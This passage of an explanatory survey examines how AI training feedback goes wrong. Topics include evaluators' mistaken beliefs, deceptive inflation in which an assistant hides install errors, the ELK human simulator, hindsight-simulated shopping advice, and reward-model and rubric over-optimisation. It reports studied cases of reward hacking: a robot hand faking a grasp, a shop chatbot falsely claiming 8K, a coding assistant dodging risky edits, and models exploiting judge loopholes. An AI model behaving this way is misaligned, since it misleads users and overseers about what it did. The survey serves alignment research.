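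Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking, and Heath used the difference between their estimates as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most set-ups only once. The agent could hardly push a box, so it had little chance to block the camera with one, and the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers.

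## Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Neither decoupling nor MONA helps when an evaluator approves of something that didn't happen. In an early case described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people compare short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

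The evaluators were right to prefer grasping, but they mistook hovering for it, so training rewarded hovering. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting for that mistaken belief. If a system has a model of the evaluator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it can treat the high rating as evidence in favour of grasping and infer how the same person would have rated what actually happened.

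### What standard training rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory for evaluators who see only part of what an agent does. Let $s$ be everything that happened and $O(s)$ the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator considers each sequence of events $s'$ that could explain this view, gives it a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$, and rates the average:

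$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $G(s')$ is the return, the total reward of $s'$ by the evaluator's own standards. Standard training assumes that evaluators see everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ and produces the policy that looks best to them.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log the evaluator reads. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers or hid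 a failure.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either thing. A silent log then looks worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 6) = -2$$

although a hidden failure is really worth −5. The first two columns of figures below show the results for this case. In the other two, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

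| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value, even odds | How it looks | True value, 10% odds | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With even odds of success, trying openly is best, but training selects the assistant that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the evaluator overestimates this policy more than the best one, so it looks better. With a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop. But the evaluator would suspect it of hiding a failure, so training selects an attempt that will probably fail visibly. This is *overjustification*, where the evaluator underestimates the policy less than the best one, but the policy is worse. They compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting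 proving to their adviser what they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

They prove that these are the only two possibilities. If a given sequence of events always looks the same to the evaluator, and the policy that looks best is not the one that is best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^{+} - \overline{E}^{-}$$

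where $J_{\text{obs}}$ is how good the policy looks on average, $J$ is how good it is, and $\overline{E}^{+}$ and $\overline{E}^{-}$ are the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. The selected policy looks better than the best one and is worse, so the left-hand side is larger for it. Either $\overline{E}^{+}$ must then be higher or $\overline{E}^{-}$ lower.

The theorem holds whatever the evaluator believes, so making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. It would help in the first case, where training selects the open attempt once the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. But in a second example, the assistant installs the NumPy package, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator takes silence for success, the assistant has no reason to install anything, and if the evaluator is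 sceptical, the assistant produces long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Standard training doesn't select the best policy, which is to install NumPy quietly, at any level of trust.

### Giving the credit to the believed event

Some invented numbers for the robot hand show how the correction works. Let $g$ be the value of a grasp and $h$ the value of hovering. People who see the hand from the front think there is a 90% chance that it is holding the ball, and rate the clip 0.9. They rate a side view that clearly shows a grasp at 1. Standard training concludes that hovering is worth 0.9, almost as much as a grasp. A system that knows what people believed solves two equations instead:

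$$0.9\,g + 0.1\,h = 0.9 \qquad g = 1$$

This gives $h = 0$, so hovering earns nothing even though people rated it highly.

Without the side view, the system has only the first equation. Setting $g = 1$ and $h = 0$ satisfies it, but so does setting $g = 0$ and $h = 9$, which would train the hand to hover. Any number of additional clips from the front would only repeat the same equation.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly what unlimited feedback leaves open. They assume that the system knows the evaluator's beliefs and how noisily the evaluator chooses between options. Two return functions then lead to the same choices if and only if they differ by a constant plus some function $G'$ that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees:

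$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every view } o$$

$G'$ must also be a return that some reward function could produce. The constant is harmless because it raises the value of every plan equally. The rest, which Lang and colleagues call the "ambiguity", can make very bad behaviour look optimal.

The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding error messages, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. Every choice the evaluator makes is consistent with success being very valuable when the messages are discarded and correspondingly less valuable when they are kept. An assistant that learned these values would discard error messages even with a perfect model of the evaluator. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the other logs provide the information missing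 from the silent one.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. Standard training selected the wrong policy every time. Corrected training selected the best policy in both NumPy cases and in the CUDA case with 10% odds, but in the CUDA case with even odds it selected a policy that still hid errors. They attributed the CUDA success to luck, because the feedback had not settled which policy was best there either.

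They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred return. The size of that second error depends on how well the feedback separates the possibilities. If the belief model puts people's confidence in the grasp at 80% when it was really 90%, the system solves $0.8 + 0.2\,h = 0.9$ and values hovering at 0.5, half as much as a real grasp.

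### Seeing everything and missing the point

Nobody forms probabilities over every sequence of events that could explain a log. Lang and colleagues suggested modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them, and Lang and Forré developed the idea. In their version, each feature $i$ has a true strength $\lambda_i$, a strength $\epsilon_i$ that the evaluator believes it has, and a value $R_i$ to the evaluator:

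$$\text{true return} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

This also covers evaluators who see everything but lack the expertise to judge it. In one example, a code reviewer misses a security vulnerability. If the reviewer never notices vulnerabilities, their ratings contain no information about how much they dislike them, and a system could conclude that the reviewer likes them.

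The system needs only one sample in which the reviewer notices a vulnerability to work out how they would have scored code whose vulnerability they missed. Suppose they give valid code a 2 and valid code with an obvious vulnerability −8. The system can infer that a vulnerability lowers the score by 10. It can then change the score of the code that the reviewer wrongly gave a 2 to −8, provided it knows that the code has a vulnerability and that the reviewer missed it.

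More generally, feedback determines the true return if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features that people believed they saw in the outcomes they rated. People can be wrong about many outcomes, but they have to recognise each thing they care about in some of them. Designers can't use the method to learn how much people would mind a danger that no evaluator has recognised, unless they already know something about how people's values relate to one another.

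Designers also can't list every feature a person cares about, but Lang and Forré show that they don't need the exact list. A richer model gives the right answer if it can represent everything the true model can and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the richer model. They suggest taking the features from inside a large AI model, because researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns in such models. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they would prompt or fine-tune the same AI model to think like a typical human evaluator.

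They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and leave the experiments to others. A model can imitate a reviewer's answers while internally representing a vulnerability the reviewer would miss. The system would then treat the reviewer's approval as informed, and might conclude that the reviewer doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Feedback also depends on what people expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the trained car drives less well than they assumed, following that preference may lead it to drive off the cliff.

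In their experiment, 138 people compared pairs of clips of a simulated car. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, a third of the participants had watched the car drive well, a third had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched neither. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extremely high confidence. This is modest evidence that people with similar values rate the same clips differently when they hold different beliefs about the agent.

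Dandekar and colleagues also calculated how much such beliefs can cost. In a simple setting with noiseless feedback, the trained agent's expected return falls short of the best that training could have achieved by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the evaluator's estimate of how well an action will turn out, measured against the beliefs that would have produced the best agent. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before it. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times $\delta$.

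In a simulated grid with cliffs, agents usually did better when the evaluator's beliefs were accurate. When half of the agent's moves were random, it averaged −7.36 if the evaluator knew this and −8.45 if the evaluator assumed it made no random moves. But the reverse held when 10% of its moves were random: it averaged 3.11 if the evaluator assumed none were and 1.47 if the evaluator knew.

The evaluator's suspicion in the CUDA example is also a belief about the agent, since it concerns how likely the agent is to hide a failure. Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average without reading any logs. Real evaluators change their opinions as they see more of the agent, so a belief model has to track what each evaluator believed at the time of each rating.

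These beliefs can also be tampered with. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators what the agent currently does before asking for feedback. They warn that the examples must be representative, because leaving out the failures would manipulate the evaluator. An agent that could choose its own examples would have a reason to leave out its failures, unless the belief model accounted for how the choice affects the evaluator's beliefs.

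### The human simulator

The correction also requires information about what really happened, which sometimes only the AI has. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans lead to a video of a safe diamond only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict those videos correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

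They can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A "direct translator" converts the AI's internal model of the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Mislabelled training cases would favour the human simulator, just as the picture mislabelled in fog favoured the wrong hypothesis about bridges.

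Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes, since a human simulator makes little use of that state. But a reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video.

Belief models have the same problem. They need a human simulator to estimate what the evaluator thought. But if the account of what really happened also comes from a human simulator, it will always match the evaluator's beliefs, so the system will find no mistakes to correct and hovering will get full credit again.

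Lang and Forré partly avoid this by never asking the AI what happened. Their system works out how much each of the network's internal features is worth and applies those values directly. A simple translation of the features into human terms must exist, but nobody has to find it. However, if one internal feature tracks how good something would look to a person, the system could explain every rating by assuming that people value that feature, and it would then be maximising appearances again. Lang and Forré's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires unambiguous feedback. More ratings wouldn't remove the ambiguity, just as they wouldn't in the bridge example.

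So belief models move the human-simulator problem but don't solve it. They are more promising where developers have their own record of events. When the booking assistant says it has booked a flight but the booking failed, the tool's log records the failure, and the assistant's messages show what the user had reason to believe. A system with both can treat the user's 5 as a rating of a real booking and infer a much lower score for the false announcement, without relying on the assistant's account of what happened.

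Most work by AI agents is harder to describe in this way. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that existing belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor to look for deception in the full record.

An AI can also use accurate knowledge of its evaluator to earn undeserved ratings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of a model different beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The difference in beliefs had little effect on how often a version from early in reinforcement learning falsified reports or broke promises, but it had a large effect on a later version.

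Developers can also prevent evaluators from forming some false beliefs, as the white lines did in the robot videos. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views.

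## Rating advice after simulated consequences

Sometimes the evaluator is mistaken about something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. None of the three on sale has it, but the chatbot says two of them do. The customer buys the cheaper of the two and rates the chatbot highly, because they won't discover the truth until they get the television home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that a chatbot trained on such ratings learned to give this answer.

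Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until after a simulated outcome:

1. The assistant talks to a simulated customer.
2. The simulated customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A simulator, or "world model", produces the outcome, such as a television that turns out not to have 8K.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome gives feedback.
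5. Training adjusts the assistant to earn better feedback.

Because the consequences are simulated, nobody has to buy a bad television and training doesn't have to wait for a delivery. The evaluator could be a person, but in the training experiments a language model played both the customer and the evaluator.

### Whose prediction counts

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the facts about the products. $EU(s, z)$ is the value the customer can expect if they act on that state of mind when those are the facts. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues compare two quantities:

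$$\text{foresight value} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,EU(s, z) \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s W(s)\,EU(s, z)$$

Here $b(s \mid z)$ is the customer's probability for $s$, and $W(s)$ is the simulator's. The assistant's words affect $EU(s, z)$ in both sums, as they should, since good advice changes what people buy. In the foresight value, they also affect the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can raise its score by making that prediction more optimistic.

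Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that the television has 8K. With invented probabilities for the simulator, the values are:

| What the assistant says | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value if the simulator thinks 8K is 10% likely | Hindsight value if it thinks 8K is 60% likely |
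|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" | Buys it | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| "None of them has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator need not encourage manipulation, provided that its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that the assistant can't change the simulated outcome by claiming that the television has 8K.

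Independent errors remove the assistant's incentive to mislead the simulator, but the assistant may still have a reason to mislead the customer. In the last column, the assistant can't change the simulator's 60% estimate, but it can still benefit by talking customers into buying a television that the simulator overrates.

The errors also can't be completely independent, because the simulated customer has to read what the assistant writes. *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested how much this matters by training agents on tasks such as handling retail orders, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. An agent trained with very predictable user replies earned more reward in training than one trained with more varied replies. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, the first agent's retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with the original simulator.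 The agent trained with more varied replies did not deteriorate with GPT-4.1.

*LOGIGEN* attributes the fall to the agent exploiting predictable phrasing, for instance by wording questions so that the simulated user gave away extra hints. The same pattern could appear if the agent had just become used to one model's phrasing. In both cases, the agent's success depends on how one simulator reacts to its words. A shopping assistant might learn wording that leads a simulated customer to the right product but confuses a real customer.

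### Training on each kind of rating

Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B playing the customers. In each scenario, a customer had to choose between three versions of a product, such as a television or a dishwasher, and needed one feature that only the assistant could look up. The customer visited two shops, made a decision in each, and then said which shop's service was more satisfactory. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant.

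They used two common training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then adjusts the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

True utility follows the scale in the television example, with one addition. If the customer also cares about price, a suitable purchase is worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77. The simulated customer also rated its satisfaction, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 to 1. In the version called partial hindsight, customers learned only about the product they bought. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

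| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Buying nothing would have given a customer a utility of 0, so the assistants trained on immediate feedback left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new replies, which gives it more chances to find ones that please the customer.

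The researchers also replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that a rough simulator can be good enough, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a television has a feature.

Dishonesty learned in the shop also showed up elsewhere. On questions from HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training with hindsight. Hindsight therefore avoided the drop but hardly improved on the original model. In the version published in 2026, Liang and colleagues also reported that hindsight gave better results than ordinary feedback for advice on restaurants and online courses.

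### What real customers thought

People took part only after training had finished. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each of them a shopping scenario with a required feature. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Both assistants were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO. Participants chose what to ask and received replies that the assistants had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it had the required feature, and everyone gave a second rating.

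| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by buyers' choice to return the product | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants, even though the one trained on immediate feedback made false claims in 80% of the scenarios and the other made none. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a serious difference in honesty. It is weaker evidence of how large that difference would be in practice, because the study used only ten scenarios and nobody spent their own money.

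All the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B. To check it, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would happen about 6% of the time even if the true agreement rate were only 75%.

### Harms that hindsight misses

In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight says only the $950 model does. The customer buys it, finds the racks do adjust, and has no reason to complain. An "oracle" version of the method tells the simulated customer about every option, which would reveal the cheaper model. But few real customers know that much, so the oracle version's ratings are hard to check.

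Real users can also fail to notice much more serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed over 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own judgement, partly because regret was often one of the signs used to identify those cases. In a separate sample of conversations, most users who had acted on false beliefs from the chatbot, for example by ending a relationship, still held those beliefs, and a later rating can't correct for a false belief that the person still holds.

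Other harms arrive after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues calculate how far these can distort a comparison between two conversations. If the simulation runs for $N$ steps after the conversation, everything later can change the difference in value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this limit is about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. But if $\gamma$ is 0.99, it is still about 120 after fifty steps. The guarantee is therefore useful for a dishwasher but not for advice about a career, where distant years matter almost as much as this one.

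Waiting for real outcomes can leave a developer with little to train on. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Receiving advice temporarily lowered their well-being, but two to three weeks later they were doing no better or worse than people who had chatted about hobbies. A developer who measured well-being only on the first day would have penalised advice that made no lasting difference, while one who waited would have had very little signal.

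Rating advice in hindsight also doesn't account for changes the assistant has made to the customer's tastes. Suppose the assistant convinces a customer who was happy with 4K that they need 8K, and then sells them an 8K television. The simulated outcome matches the promise and the customer is delighted, though they would otherwise have kept their money. The formulas treat the customer's preferences as fixed, so a designer would have to add a baseline of the kind that Carroll and colleagues examined.

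*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive after talking to an AI that sought a relationship than after talking to one that avoided it. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions and their psychosocial health did not improve, but their attachment persisted. A rating collected months later could therefore come from someone who is attached to a companion chatbot that does them no good.

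### Learning from simulated and real users

A simulated customer is useful only if it complains when a real one would. *OdysSim* (2026) compared models playing the user with real people dealing with an AI agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic, which fits their training as helpful, agreeable assistants. A model with only 8 billion parameters, trained to simulate human behaviour, reacted most like real users. Agreeable simulated customers might forgive a missing feature, which would undo the benefit of showing them the outcome.

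Better simulators seem to produce better assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a small assistant with several simulators, and the specially trained ones led to the highest average scores on checklists for judging replies. The reward was the average rating across the turns of a conversation, so it did not include later consequences. *UserRL* (2025) found that agents trained with simulated users also did well with other simulators and, in some evaluations, with real people. Making simulated users less ideal doesn't necessarily help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who left out information that the reward depended on, but none of its training schedules served such users better than training with more forthcoming ones.

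Developers can also infer satisfaction from what real users say next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method scores each word $y_i$ of the reply by how much the complaint changes its probability:

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $x$ is the request, $o$ is the user's follow-up message and $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far. The unwanted words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so training discourages them. This hindsight extends only as far as the user's next message, so a customer who thanks the assistant for a false promise would reinforce that promise.

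Results from real conversations are mixed. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on users' conversations and comments clearly improved on strong baselines, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) concludes that such feedback is a noisy learning signal. Meta chose heart reactions for its chatbot partly because people who left more of them were more likely to be using it a week later, but the version that earned the most hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Han and colleagues warn that retention itself can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

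The company Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on real consequences. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training signals that include whether users keep the assistant's edits and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor can release an updated model every five hours. In live tests, users kept edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The team prefer real users because a simulated user always introduces some error.

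Collecting feedback from real users brings back the problems of recorded feedback, however. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both faults, and argues that real users make cheating harder to get away with because they are trying to get something done. That only helps with faults users notice while the company is still collecting feedback. If a shop stops collecting it at the checkout, it will miss complaints from customers who later discover that their purchase lacks 8K.

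## Reward models and AI judges under optimisation pressure

Cursor can measure how users react to an edit only after someone has received it. During training, a language model writes far more answers than people could read, so nobody rates most of them. Developers therefore usually train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and reward the language model for answers that score well. An answer that nobody reads can't change anyone's standards, which removes the most direct way of tampering with the evaluator. But training can still favour answers that the reward model overrates.

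### Predicting a choice between two answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard method. People see a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and pick the one they prefer. The method assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the difference in reward determines how likely people are to choose $y$:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

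This is the Boltzmann model with two options, so a difference of 2.2 again means that people choose the better answer 90% of the time. The reward model $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable numbers $\phi$, learns by minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer a person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and the sum runs over all the recorded choices. If the network scores the chosen answer 2.2 higher, that pair adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it scores the chosen answer 2.2 lower, the pair adds 2.3.

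Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the target as a set of hypothetical preferences. Each person has a preference between any two answers they could have seen, but the data contain only the choices they made. To infer the preferences from those choices, a developer has to assume that people who rate one kind of answer don't differ systematically from people who rate another. This assumption fails if medical experts ask most of the obscure questions and also like jargon, and the reward model may then predict that everyone likes jargon. The features that people care about must also vary separately in the data. Complete answers are rarely short, so it can be hard to tell whether people chose an answer for its completeness or its length.

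Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving them. The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, if one answer scores 5 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 150. The penalty discourages answers that the original model would almost never have written, for which the reward model had little training data. It is less useful against answers that the reward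 model overrates but the original model already wrote fairly often.

### Judges and rubrics

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to score answers. The model might compare an answer with a reference solution or grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls rubrics a standard way to train language models on tasks whose answers a program can't check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 Anthropic method that guides training with one fixed set of principles for all tasks.

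For each criterion $k$, the judge decides whether the answer meets it ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for the booking assistant gives 5 points for saying whether the flight is booked, 3 for the departure time and 2 for the price. An honest report that the booking failed scores 5 out of 10. A false claim that the flight is booked, with a time and a price, scores 10 out of 10, even though the judge has applied every criterion as written.

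Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect than a single number from a network, but they can also move it further from any person's judgement. If another model writes the criteria, as in the rubric collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used, no person has rated an answer at any stage.

### Why selection finds errors

Even an evaluator that is right on average will overrate the answers it ranks highest. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate answers. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score for each is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The highest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages about 3.24. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages

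$$3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$$

Value and error contribute equally to the spread in scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3. The reward model's errors were not systematic, but choosing the highest score also selected a large error.

More searching still helps in this case, although the gap between score and value keeps growing. The result is different if the errors have heavy tails, which means that very large ones are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The last column of this table draws the errors from a standard example, Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom:

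| Number of candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | less than 0.01 |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 40. Almost no answer is good enough to earn that score on quality alone, so the top-scoring answer is nearly always an ordinary one with a very large error. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a million candidates is then hardly better than picking one at random.

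Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of decline at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed the curve

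$$d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. For reinforcement learning they fitted $d\,(a - b \log d)$, and larger reward models did better in both cases. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing rubrics before training begins, still cites this as the basic result on over-optimisation.

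The selection example makes real judges look more reliable than they are in one respect, because it treats their errors as random and independent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus noise plus a bias, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that assert their own quality. A language model can learn to trigger a bias every time, which it can't do with noise.

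### Which flaw training finds first

Some AI judges mark an answer as correct when it contains only a stray symbol or an opening phrase with no solution after it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these flaws a model will exploit during training. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiplied how often the model produced each trick before training by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result the trick's exposure.

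In one study, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using seven different judges. The model initially used the 14 tricks they studied only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so they first trained it on examples that contained the tricks. It then exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only 6. In one later pair of runs, a judge accepted one trick 61% of the time and another 90%. The model exploited the trick with the 61% acceptance rate because it had started out using it several times as often.

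A more accurate judge was sometimes easier to exploit. One judge scored 0.979 on a standard accuracy test, compared with 0.933 for the model it was built from. But it accepted one of the tricks on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its predecessor. On hard problems, the language model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and its predecessor in one.

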